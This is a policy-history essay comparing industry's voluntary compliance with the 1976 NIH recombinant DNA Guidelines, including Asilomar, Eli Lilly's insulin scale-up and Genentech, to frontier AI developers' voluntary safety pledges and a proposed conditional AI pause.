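# Voluntary compliance in recombinant DNA and in frontier AI: where the comparison fails and what carries over to an AI pause

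## The recombinant DNA rules and AI companies' safety promises

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy the result. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, issued safety rules for this work, the NIH Guidelines. The rules were binding on laboratories that took NIH money for the work, but not on companies. Johnson (1982) reported in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that most of industry had decided to follow them anyway.

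People now cite the episode in arguments about artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have made voluntary safety promises, and some people want them to also agree to halt specified work if a defined warning sign appears. If biotechnology companies once followed rules that nobody could enforce against them, perhaps AI companies can do the same. The value of the precedent depends partly on what those rules were and what the AI companies have promised.

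### The technique and the fear

A bacterium carries most of its DNA in a chromosome and a little more in small loops called plasmids. Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that a scientist takes out a plasmid, cuts it open with an enzyme, and mixes it with another organism's DNA, cut the same way. Some of the loops close up again with a piece of foreign DNA inside. The scientist puts these back into bacteria, which copy the foreign piece along with their own genes each time they divide. The insert is usually one gene or less in a cell that already has thousands, so the cell is still essentially a bacterium. Researchers get as many copies of the inserted DNA as they want to study and, if the bacterium can read the gene, a supply of the protein it codes for, such as human insulin.

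One gene might also be enough to do harm. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued the rules, recounts a case from 1971 in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, learned of the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned to object. The virus could make human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and the experiment might put its genes into *E. coli*. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the step that would have moved the hybrid into the bacterium.

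Besides tumour viruses, people worried that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire a gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance, and then pass it to other bacteria. In *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental impact statement, the National Institutes of Health reviewed the possible routes and thought most of them unlikely to lead far, because foreign genes usually slow a bacterium's growth. In its worked example, a new strain makes up 90 per cent of a population but grows 10 per cent more slowly than its natural rival. After 207 generations, or about eight days at one generation an hour, the new strain is down to one cell in a million. Antibiotic resistance was the obvious exception, because the foreign gene could help its carrier survive. The agency also stated that the technique had produced no known hazardous organisms. In 1976, both the assessment of the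 danger and the confidence that containment would deal with it rested on informed guesswork.

### From a letter to a set of rules

In the summer of 1973, the biochemist Herbert Boyer spoke at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting of specialists. He described using an enzyme to splice together two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic. Two researchers there asked the chairs to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, the leading US scientific society, and ask it to set up a study committee. They also agreed to publish the letter.

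The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee published its own letter in July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily defer certain experiments, chiefly those involving new toxin or resistance genes and the DNA of animal viruses. Most accounts call this 1974 deferral the moratorium. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists observed it universally, though many protested. The committee also asked NIH for an advisory body to draft guidelines and called for an international meeting.

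That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people attended, most of them molecular biologists. On the last morning Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, gauged opinion by proposing a sentence saying that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over." By Fredrickson's account, the participants overwhelmingly agreed on that sentence but argued a good deal over the rest. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. The statement matched the level of containment to the suspected hazard and kept a few experiments off limits.

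NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) met the day after the conference ended and adopted the statement as interim guidance. The statement had little force for the next sixteen months, and NIH itself described the restrictions of that period as resting on the research community's voluntary compliance. Meanwhile, the RAC debated three drafts of more detailed guidelines. When NIH released the final Guidelines on 23 June 1976, it told the press that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions (National Institutes of Health, 1976).

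### How the Guidelines worked

The Guidelines banned some experiments and assigned each of the others a containment level, which combined laboratory barriers with a weakened host organism. More worrying experiments required higher levels. DNA from primates, for example, ranked as more dangerous than DNA from simpler organisms because primates are more closely related to us and their DNA was thought more likely to carry something that could affect people.

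The laboratory barriers, or physical containment, came in four grades:

- **P1** was an ordinary microbiology laboratory with open benches and good habits.
- **P2** added limits on who could enter during experiments, and enclosed safety cabinets for work that threw up a lot of airborne droplets.
- **P3** cut the laboratory off from public areas and kept air flowing inwards.
- **P4** was a sealed facility of the kind used for the most dangerous known diseases, with airlocks, showers on the way out, and experiments done through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

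Biological containment, an idea that took hold at Asilomar, meant using organisms that would die if they escaped. The lowest grade was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which does not readily settle in the human bowel. For the next grade, scientists had to cripple that strain genetically until, on average, only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The highest grade also required feeding tests in animals to confirm that survival rate.

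Most of the supervision was local. The scientist in charge assessed the hazard and applied the safeguards. A biosafety committee at the scientist's institution reviewed the work, and from the end of 1978 it had to include outsiders who could represent the surrounding community. Above them, the NIH director decided on exceptions and changes to the rules, with advice from the RAC. *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, described the arrangement as local self-regulation with very limited federal oversight.

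The rule that mattered most to industry limited the size of cultures. By the time of that study, nobody covered by the Guidelines could grow more than 10 litres of recombinant culture unless NIH agreed, case by case, that the DNA was well characterised and free of harmful sequences. According to the study, cultures above that size were in practice trial runs for industrial production. The limit therefore mainly concerned manufacturers, the one group the Guidelines could not bind.

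The NIH Guidelines could not bind companies that paid for their own research, because the only penalty for breaking them was the loss or restriction of NIH funding. NIH could suspend, end or attach conditions to its funding for the offending project or for every project at the institution. This was a serious threat to a university. Any institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA work had to apply the Guidelines to all such work on its premises, whoever funded it. NIH had no power to fine, license or shut down a company that funded its own work.

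NIH hoped from the beginning that others would copy the rules, and the 1976 impact statement lists that influence among their objectives. But the original Guidelines did not mention the private sector, according to Talbot. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none reached the floor of either chamber. Talbot names New York State, Maryland and several towns that made the Guidelines mandatory, so the National Library of Medicine's statement that no federal, state or local controls became law looks like a mistake. Elsewhere, companies could ignore the Guidelines. NIH did not add a procedure for voluntary compliance, Part VI, until January 1980, by which time firms such as Eli Lilly were already applying for permission to exceed the 10-litre limit.

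### What AI companies have promised

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law requires a company to make or keep. Seven companies made the first prominent set in July 2023, when they agreed with the White House to test their models for dangers before release, protect the models from theft and share information about risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

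A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities call for which safeguards. It might require, for example, that once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company must guard the model more closely and block certain uses before releasing it. The precautions depend on the suspected hazard, as they do with containment levels. But each AI developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it. NIH wrote the biotechnology rules, with public comment, and a company that wanted them loosened had to persuade a federal committee.

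AI companies kept making new pledges in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed what *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments to AI safety practices. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports what is almost certainly the same document under another title, and gives its main contents as independent audits and internal controls. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) presents it as pointing towards a standard for self-regulation. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, a French declaration that promises shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the declaration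 lacks teeth. The Dumfries House Principles, ten principles negotiated in Britain, followed in early December. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft as signatories.

A company can keep promises to test, audit and report while it carries on developing, but a conditional pause would require it to stop. Such a pause halts specified AI work when a stated trigger is met and ends when the work passes stated exit criteria, which are tests fixed in advance. The Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks cannot be kept below a threshold comes close to the first part of this, the triggered halt. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees and executives at the companies also called for an international framework, which does not yet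 exist, that could deliberately slow frontier development if risks outran human oversight.

### Four things that are easy to run together

Short accounts of biotechnology's history tend to merge three separate episodes into one story, in which scientists saw a danger, everyone paused, industry followed the rules, and it all worked out. They then use this story to support an AI pause, which has yet to happen. The episodes involve different people, who gave up different things for different reasons.

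| | Who holds back | From what | Held to it by | Comparison with AI that it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' deferral, 1974–75 | Individual researchers | Certain experiments, for about seven months | Professional obligation | The role of scientists; the design of a pause |
| Rules binding on grant-holders, from 1976 | Institutions with NIH money for the work | Banned experiments, and any work without the required containment | Loss of funding | Outside pressure; how officials reassessed the hazard |
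| Companies' voluntary compliance | Biotechnology and drug companies | The same, plus production above 10 litres without approval | No NIH penalty | How well each industry kept its word; cost and competition; outside pressure; the number of firms |
| Conditional pause | Frontier developers | Specified AI work, from trigger to exit | Whatever the agreement provides | What the other three can teach about a pause |

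Advocates of voluntary AI commitments most need the example of the companies, which complied without a general halt. They went on cloning genes and scaling up production while following the containment rules and, for large cultures, waiting for approval. Their record is therefore evidence about whether firms will accept safeguards and some delay without being forced to. The 1974 deferral was a real halt, but the scientists who called it worked at universities and research institutes, and it covered a short list of experiments for less than a year.

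## Three readings of the biotechnology precedent

People who look back on these episodes disagree about what they show, and Paul Berg has supplied arguments for nearly every view. Some think voluntary restraint worked and could work again for AI. Others agree that it worked, but credit conditions that AI lacks. A third group rejects this success story, arguing either that scientists used self-regulation to keep decisions in their own hands or that there was never much danger to guard against.

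### Voluntary restraint worked

Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that people often hold up Asilomar as proof that scientists can regulate themselves. Much of that reputation comes from Berg. In a 2004 essay for the Nobel Prize website, Berg attributed the success to trust: the public believed the scientists raising the alarm because they were doing the experiments themselves and had every reason to want to be left alone. More than a tenth of those at Asilomar were journalists, who were free to report the quarrels as well as the outcome once the meeting ended. Scientists gave something up, Congress passed no restrictive law, and the research flourished.

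The biochemist Maxine Singer had helped to organise Asilomar. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) credit the scientists' openness with leading officials to adopt rules that began strict and loosened as knowledge grew. Twenty years later, most of the experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught some of them. Berg and Singer recommend the same approach for other hazards, where governments often wait for a disaster before acting, or keep strict rules long after the risk has proved small. An AI company might likewise accept a demanding rule more readily if it expected the rule to be relaxed in response to good evidence.

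Trust came less smoothly than this suggests. Fredrickson, who dealt with the aftermath as head of NIH, describes an angry public struggle over whether the research should resume at all.

Katja Grace applied the history to AI. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, was writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with AI risk, and wanted to know whether preparing for that risk was unrealistically ambitious. She listed six things that made it look unpromising:

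- The danger is new.
- Few eminent scientists worry about it.
- The predictions are complicated.
- The remedies are of little use if the danger is not real.
- There is little chance to learn from mistakes.
- People have to act fifteen years or more ahead.

An earlier effort that succeeded despite most of these obstacles would be mildly encouraging. The recombinant DNA effort faced most of them, except that eminent scientists led it and the hazard lay in experiments that people were ready to do at once. Both differences from AI have shrunk since 2015. AI researchers as eminent as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now warn of catastrophe, and developers write safeguards for models they are about to release.

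Grace concluded that informal pressure was the main reason for compliance, both with the 1974 deferral and among companies, which followed the Guidelines "more rigorously than most academic organizations." This finding strongly supports the case for voluntary AI commitments, but it rests mainly on Grace's interviews with Berg and with David Baltimore, another of Asilomar's organisers, some forty years after the conference. Baltimore told her that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation the RAC made. Berg said companies complied because their plants stood among communities that would have picketed a company caught ignoring the rules, and because they could afford secure facilities that universities could not.

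Those are good reasons to expect compliance, but neither man could check it. Berg also told Grace that for the first five or ten years most corporate laboratories had nobody who knew how to use the technique. Those laboratories could easily follow the rules because they were not doing the work the rules covered.

Grace is more cautious about how far the restraint would have gone. If dangerous organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak, the procedures halve the problem when the organism causes stomach aches, but only delay the disaster by a month when it wipes out civilisation. She also doubts that biologists would have closed down a large part of their field merely because the work had come to look riskier, since they wanted to continue and some thought nobody should ever constrain science. A complete halt would have been a vast sacrifice, and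 she thinks the smaller sacrifices scientists did make are probably weak evidence about whether they would have accepted a halt. This matters for an AI pause, which would ask companies to stop their main line of work.

The optimistic reading also depends on countries being able to keep safety rules without falling behind. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) disputes the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win an AI race. He argues that a lead gained by giving up oversight does not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. He also argues that good rules need not slow anyone down. Financial firms that tested products under a British regulator's supervision won authorisation 40 per cent faster than usual, and the median US review time for a new drug fell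 from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.

Both figures compare one form of regulation with another. They show that governments can make rules quicker to satisfy, but not that regulated companies move as fast as unregulated ones. Abiri's better evidence is a meta-analysis of 58 studies of environmental regulation, which found that strict rules tended to encourage innovation. But factories had years to adapt to those rules, and a lead of a few months may matter more to an AI company than it did to them.

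### It worked under conditions that AI lacks

Berg himself doubted that anyone could repeat Asilomar. He wrote in the 2004 essay that it had been possible because the danger took the public by surprise, the scientists who announced it also offered a plan, and they settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form. Later disputes over stem cells and genetically modified crops involved economic interests and moral conflicts that a meeting of experts could not resolve.

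Four years later Berg emphasized timing. He argued that publicly funded scientists should work out early, with the public, how to regulate a new technology, because once corporate scientists dominate the research, "it will simply be too late." *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) quotes this line against the AI industry. In an interview that Grace reproduces, Berg described how this had happened in biology. He said Congress was moving towards a ban on recombinant DNA research until Genentech appeared and sold its first shares, and then "the whole thing disappeared." The dates do not quite fit, since the sixteen bills date from 1977 and Genentech did not sell shares to the public until 1980. Still, legislators may well have noticed earlier that an industry was coming.

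The astronomer Martin Rees made a similar argument in 2003, which Grace also quotes. Rees thought a voluntary consensus would by then be "far harder to achieve" because there were many more scientists and commercial pressure had made them more competitive. By his reasoning, fierce competition among frontier AI developers makes a consensus harder to reach, but their small number makes it easier.

In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Matthew Cobb (2025), who has written a history of genetic engineering, reports from the February 2025 meeting that marked Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. Some 300 people came from six continents. They eventually published 27 separate statements rather than try to agree on a single document, and each statement needed support from only about a tenth of them. Cobb points out that the 1975 meeting had one limited aim, which a vote could achieve. Cobb's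 main lesson is that people must argue about a technology before it becomes a business, and Cobb thinks that with AI they have missed their chance and little can be done until the harm becomes overwhelming.

All of this concerns how scientists came to agree in 1974 and 1975, and it does not explain how companies behaved. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, and it was soon racing university laboratories to make human insulin, under rules that bound the universities but not Genentech. If firms in that position complied, "too late" is too strong, because competition does not rule out voluntary restraint.

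Berg apparently believed both that companies had behaved well and that self-regulation has no chance of working in corporate science. These beliefs are consistent if commercial interests interfere more with writing good rules than with following them. NIH issued the Guidelines before most companies had any recombinant DNA work to regulate, whereas AI developers are already competing when they write their safety frameworks.

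Even the university scientists were less free of commercial interests than this suggests. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that on 24 June 1974 Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist, told the university's licensing office about the gene-cloning method he had developed with Boyer. A month later both men signed the Berg committee's letter calling for the deferral. Stanford applied for a patent in November, during the deferral.

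Two weeks before Asilomar, the university's licensing manager wrote to an administrator about how it would look to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow." Cohen insisted that he would gain nothing personally. Berg knew about the application by then and feared that publicity would derail the safety discussions. Cobb agrees that publicity would have made self-regulation look like a way to get rich quickly. A commercial interest therefore existed before Asilomar, but most participants didn't know about it. Still, much less money was at stake in a pending patent than is at stake in AI.

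### Scientists kept control

Some historians and sociologists think the success story leaves out the politics. Sheldon Krimsky, whose *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) is an early social history of the controversy, complained that the organisers had asked only about the dangers of experiments the participants wanted to do. Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the technique in weapons. The organisers also considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and about who should direct the research, but, as Yi recounts, they left him out.

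The organisers also managed disagreement among the scientists. One working group wanted its report on plasmids published in full, but the organisers refused because readers might take it for a minority report. Baltimore had already warned that if the scientists could not agree, others would decide the issue for them. Grace draws on Krimsky for this episode and lists it among her reasons to doubt that the process would have coped with a worse danger.

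Berg and Singer reply that the agenda was deliberately narrow because the meeting was short and human genetic engineering was too remote to discuss usefully. That is a reasonable defence of the conference's agenda, but it is less convincing as a reason for leaving out weapons. According to Cobb, the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

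The defence also does not cover NIH's later handling of the draft Guidelines. NIH held a public hearing on them, and the historian Susan Wright sorted the objections into three kinds. Some speakers thought too little was known about the risks, some wanted more public representation, and others pointed out that the rules would not apply to privately funded research. NIH nevertheless issued the Guidelines much as the scientists had recommended, leaving private research to voluntary compliance.

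Both sides agree that self-regulation helped keep Congress from passing restrictive laws. Berg and Singer count this as an achievement. Cobb is less admiring and says the scientists accepted modest reform because they feared harsher federal rules. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, objects to self-regulation itself, arguing that people who stand to profit from a technology should not be the ones who decide what it is for. In 2018 Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science policy, called for a global observatory on gene editing that would bring in a wider range of views.

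Blue and Hogan extend this criticism to AI. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, invited AI researchers and entrepreneurs to Asilomar, where they drew up 23 voluntary principles. Blue and Hogan think the institute copied the weakest part of the 1975 conference, the closed meeting of experts, and dropped the best part, its leadership by publicly funded scientists. They write that the people behind the AI version had money in the technology. Prominent critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were absent. Many of the principles were also vague. One called for "healthy" exchanges between researchers and policy-makers without explaining what "healthy" meant.

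Blue and Hogan fault the biologists for keeping to laboratory safety and the AI researchers for going beyond known harms to speculate about extinction. Their underlying complaint in both cases is about who gets to choose the subject, although the two criticisms look inconsistent. On this view, even perfect compliance would not be very reassuring, because the companies would have chosen their own promises.

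### The letters of 1974 and 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called for a halt as well. Its open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Blue and Hogan compare it with the Berg letter and note that the biologists stopped first, to make time for a conference and a set of rules, whereas the AI conference and principles came six years before the call to stop.

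Other differences probably matter more. The eleven people who signed the Berg letter included the two whose method had made the experiments easy, so the signatories were restraining themselves as well as their colleagues, whereas most signatories of the 2023 letter were asking other people to stop.

The biologists also asked for less than the AI letter did. They wanted a halt to two kinds of experiment and only urged care over a third, the joining of animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Baltimore later explained, in a passage Grace takes from Krimsky, that the case against this third kind was vaguer and that a strong demand would have been harder to get accepted. The AI letter applied to every system more powerful than GPT-4, and those were the systems the leading companies were competing to build.

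The two letters also set different conditions for ending their pauses. The 1974 letter, quoted in *Session I Keynote* (Baltimore, 2022), asked scientists to wait until the hazards "have been better evaluated" or until someone had developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. These conditions were loose, and in practice a conference decided when they had been met. The 2023 letter set a period of six months for laboratories and outside experts to write and adopt safety protocols, but that period could have ended without anyone learning whether the next model was safe.

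No frontier developer paused in response to the letter. Blue and Hogan rated the chances of a pause as "slim to none" because it went against the companies' interest in profit. They also report that Gebru, Bender and two colleagues accused the letter's backers of exaggerating what AI systems could do. That accusation has become harder to defend as the systems have improved, but the point about profit still holds.

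### The caution was needless

Some of the scientists involved thought the research needed no restraint. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, soon came to oppose all regulation. According to Cobb, he heckled at Asilomar that nobody could even measure the risks. He called the conference "the worst week of my life," according to Evilutionary Biologist's blog post *Asilomar '75* (2008).

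Cohen and Boyer were just as bitter in recollections that Grace quotes. Cohen described an almost religious fervour and "a sort of witch hunt," in which scientists were afraid to say what they thought. Boyer, one of the founders of the biotechnology industry, called the conference that led to its safety rules a nightmare and said it had been counterproductive. Both men had an interest in the outcome because they had a patent application pending at the time, but they could still have been right about the bacteria.

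Berg and Singer conceded in 1995 that, in the overwhelming judgement of scientists since, those who had seen no risk at all in the bacteria were right. Researchers had by then done millions of experiments without incident, and had learned that genes move between species in nature anyway. Distillations, a history of science magazine, reports that Berg was already unsure by March 1977 whether he would call for the halt again. He and Singer also admit that some of the caution lasted longer than the reasons for it. In 1995 American regulators still treated crops made with recombinant DNA more strictly than conventionally bred crops, although breeders make genetic changes that nobody has identified. Opponents of an AI pause can likewise object in advance that rules based on conjecture will delay real benefits and then prove hard to remove.

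As Grace points out, a person can think a disaster unlikely and still sensibly guard against it, so a good outcome does not show that the precautions were foolish. Scientists disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better in 1975. Watson's heckle could support either side, since being unable to measure a risk is also a reason to go slowly. The new rules also had a side benefit, since researchers had been entering the field with no training in handling microbes and now had to learn.

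We can conclude very little about AI from the harmless outcome of recombinant DNA research, because that outcome depended on facts about bacteria and genes. But it does weaken the optimistic reading, because biologists and companies accepted strict rules while the evidence increasingly suggested that the rules would soon be relaxed. We don't know whether they would have held back for years if the evidence had got worse.

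### What the disagreement turns on

Part of this is a dispute about values. Whether it was good to keep Congress out depends on who ought to decide such things, and no archive will answer that. But the readings also depend on questions of fact:

- Did biotechnology companies really follow the rules, and have AI developers kept their own promises? The optimistic reading needs more than Berg's and Baltimore's memories.
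- What did compliance cost a company, and how much ground did it lose to rivals? Rees and Cobb expect commercial pressure to defeat restraint, while Abiri thinks well-designed rules need not slow a company much.
- How voluntary was the compliance? If companies were afraid of legislation, lawsuits or angry neighbours, AI promises may need something similar behind them.
- Did it help that the field was small and that scientists led it? Rees and Berg both think so, but they were describing researchers and not firms.
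- How did biologists establish that the hazard was small, and could AI developers find out in a comparable way? A pause with exit criteria depends on there being some test that a safe system would pass and a dangerous one would fail.

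## What biotechnology companies did under voluntary rules

Berg and Baltimore remembered companies following the rules. In a 1982 briefing, Judith Johnson told Congress that most of the industry had chosen to comply, but she didn't say how many companies there were or how anyone had checked. The evidence is good for only one company, Eli Lilly, because it repeatedly asked NIH for permission to scale up its production of human insulin. For the rest of the industry, we have a few people's memories and a study for Congress, which found no violations by companies but gave several reasons why violations might have gone unnoticed.

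### Eli Lilly's insulin

The drug company Lilly had made insulin since the 1920s by extracting it from the pancreases of slaughtered cattle and pigs, so the supply depended on how much meat people ate. In the early 1970s the company began to worry about a shortage, because the number of Americans using insulin was growing by 5 or 6 per cent a year and the supply of glands had fallen. Bacteria carrying a gene for human insulin would let the company make the hormone without animal glands.

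Irving Johnson, Lilly's vice president of research, gives the company's account in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* (1983). Lilly had started work on recombining DNA by 1972 and stopped until after the Asilomar conference, so at least one company observed the 1974 deferral too. How long Lilly stopped is less clear, because Johnson also describes the release of the Guidelines in June 1976 as the end of a two-year moratorium.

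Lilly then hired Genentech, which engineered bacteria to make the two halves of the insulin molecule. The partners had succeeded in the laboratory by September 1978, but to sell insulin Lilly would have to grow the bacteria in industrial tanks, which would exceed the 10-litre limit.

According to Irving Johnson, people in industry never thought this limit was reasonable. They were used to containing microbes in much larger volumes. He says the figure came from the amount that a laboratory could conveniently handle with ordinary centrifuges, and that nobody had suggested a safe organism became more dangerous in bulk. Lilly asked for permission anyway:

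- **June 1979:** Lilly made the first application to the RAC for an exception to the limit.
- **September 1979:** The RAC recommended approval.
- **October 1979:** The NIH director allowed Lilly to use 150-litre containers.
- **1980:** NIH allowed 2,000-litre containers. RAC representatives and NIH officials had visited the plant before Lilly made the request, which included detailed engineering specifications and operating procedures.
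- **By February 1983:** Lilly was routinely using 10,000-gallon fermenters, which hold about 38,000 litres.

Lilly also built equipment to suit the rules. Young (2006), in the oral history *Director of Manufacturing at Genentech*, recalls working on the project as an engineer at Lilly before he changed employers. His team designed a fermenter that ran under negative pressure, so that any leak would draw air in rather than let bacteria out. This was awkward because manufacturers normally worry about stray microbes getting in and spoiling the batch. Young attended a RAC meeting to explain the system and ask permission to use it. He remembers the fermenter as holding 100 litres, a little less than in Irving Johnson's account.

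This is strong evidence that Lilly complied with the rule that mattered most to industry. The company thought the limit was pointless and had a valuable product waiting, but it still spent four months getting permission to use a tank about the size of a bathtub. The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer that asked an outside committee for permission before each larger training run and waited for the answer.

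Irving Johnson had an obvious interest in presenting Lilly well, but other people saw some of what he describes. The Office of Technology Assessment confirms that the RAC began considering industrial applications in September 1979. NIH approved some early applications on condition that it could inspect the facilities, and it made at least one inspection. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers to workers, also inspected Lilly's operation and published a favourable report.

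The last step, a nineteenfold increase from 2,000 litres to 10,000 gallons, is harder to confirm. Irving Johnson mentions no separate permission for it. In 1981 companies still needed NIH's approval each time they scaled up the same project, which many considered a waste of time. The rules loosened over the next two years, so Lilly may not have needed permission by then.

Young also doubts that "voluntary" was quite the right word. He says Lilly wanted to be "good guys" and thought it best to work with regulators, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had also said it would look for compliance when it considered the company's application to sell the drug. Lilly needed the FDA's approval to sell insulin in the United States, so its good record may be weak evidence of how a company without such a regulator would behave.

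### Genentech in the laboratory

Genentech's scientists were doing research in small flasks, and the Guidelines affected them much less. Daniel Yansura, who joined in June 1978 and worked on insulin, says in another oral history, *Senior Scientist at Genentech* (Yansura, 2002), that the Guidelines had little impact on the company. To him, ten litres was an enormous volume, and the limit was a problem for Lilly.

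The containment rules hardly affected the insulin work either, because Genentech used a synthetic gene. Rival teams under Walter Gilbert and Howard Goodman were trying to clone the natural human gene. Yansura says this required a P4 laboratory, which was difficult even to find. Genentech's partners built their gene from chemicals instead. It encoded the same human protein, but it had a different DNA sequence and left out parts of the natural gene. It therefore counted as non-human DNA under the Guidelines, and Genentech could clone it on an open bench. Yansura found the distinction absurd in some ways, though it helped his company.

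Genentech followed the rules as written, but in this case the rules required very little. We cannot tell from its compliance whether it would have accepted a long delay if the synthetic gene had counted as human.

Genentech's work on a vaccine for foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle and pigs, was a weaker test of voluntary compliance than it appears. Yansura says the Guidelines applied and the team had to work in a P4 facility, and it used the government's laboratory on Plum Island, off Long Island. All research with the live virus had to take place there anyway, so Genentech had no easier option to turn down.

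Memories like these also have gaps. Yansura agreed with his interviewer that the 10-litre limit had disappeared by the time Genentech was working on human growth hormone, its next big product. He was probably wrong, since the limit was still in force in 1981. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, names Genentech and Lilly as companies that voluntarily submitted proposals to the committee. He wrote this in the foreword to the later memoir by Fredrickson, the NIH director who ruled on those proposals. A scientist could apparently work at Genentech for years without knowing much about the company's dealings with NIH.

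Dennis Kleid, a colleague of Yansura's, had already worked under the binding version of the rules. In *Scientist and Patent Agent at Genentech* (Kleid, 2002), he describes an earlier job at the Stanford Research Institute, where scientists had to fund their work with outside grants. He wanted to clone the *lac* operator, a short piece of bacterial DNA that helps switch genes on and off. Because the money came from NIH, the institute needed a biosafety committee, and it didn't have one. A vice president objected that the research was controversial and would attract protesters, as the institute's military work had during the Vietnam War. It took Kleid a year to get permission. A company that funded the same experiment itself could have avoided that delay without any penalty from NIH.

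### The RAC asks for binding rules

The RAC, which was about to start reviewing companies' plans, voted in May 1979 that institutions without NIH funding should have to follow the Guidelines. The vote came a month before Lilly's first application, with nine members in favour, six against and six abstaining. But Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary whose department included NIH, decided to continue drafting provisions for voluntary compliance. These became Part VI of the Guidelines in January 1980. Irving Johnson says that Lilly, other companies and the drug industry's trade association helped develop the compliance procedures.

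Part VI gave companies a parallel version of the system that universities used, with extra protection for trade secrets. As the Office of Technology Assessment describes it, the process went roughly like this:

1. The company set up a biosafety committee. Under the Guidelines it needed at least five members, at least a fifth of them outsiders.
2. The committee reviewed the company's recombinant DNA projects and approved those that met the Guidelines.
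3. The company prepared to register its projects with NIH. Federal agencies must release most of their records to anyone who asks, though trade secrets are exempt. The company could therefore first show its documents to the department's freedom of information officer, who gave an informal opinion on whether the department would have to release them. If the answer was yes, the company got the documents back.
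4. If the company wanted to exceed 10 litres, it applied to NIH, which judged for itself whether the DNA met the standard for large cultures. When an application contained trade secrets, NIH had to consult the company about the wording of any public notice, and the RAC discussed the application in closed session.

The review of the plant itself soon became lighter. At first an applicant had to describe its laboratory practices and containment equipment. In April 1980 NIH published recommendations for large-scale work, which set containment levels and called for a safety officer and, at the P3 level, health checks on workers. From September 1980 an applicant only had to state which level it would use, and its own biosafety committee decided whether the plant was good enough. RAC members could still visit, but only to gather information. Lilly's plans for 2,000-litre tanks therefore received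 closer attention than a later company's might have.

Some RAC members remained unhappy with the arrangement. At a meeting in June 1980, Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds." She argued that it achieved none of the aims of regulation and also gave up the benefits of being unregulated. The committee was approving companies' projects without any authority over them.

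Most of the speakers at that meeting wanted the regular regulatory agencies to take over, and NIH's director said that NIH must avoid becoming a regulator. But the committee coordinating the federal agencies had been studying the question since January without deciding what it could do. According to Walters, Fredrickson encouraged the RAC to carry on until other agencies were ready.

King's objection was a little too strong. The voluntary system got Lilly to hand over its engineering plans and let officials look around the plant before it scaled up, both of which a regulator would want. But the system only worked on companies that came forward. King was also right about the stamp of approval, since people living near a plant might easily assume that someone would check on the plant after a federal committee approved it.

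### The assessment of 1981

In an April 1981 study, the Office of Technology Assessment reported "no evidence of industrial noncompliance" but gave five reasons to doubt that the voluntary programme was effective.

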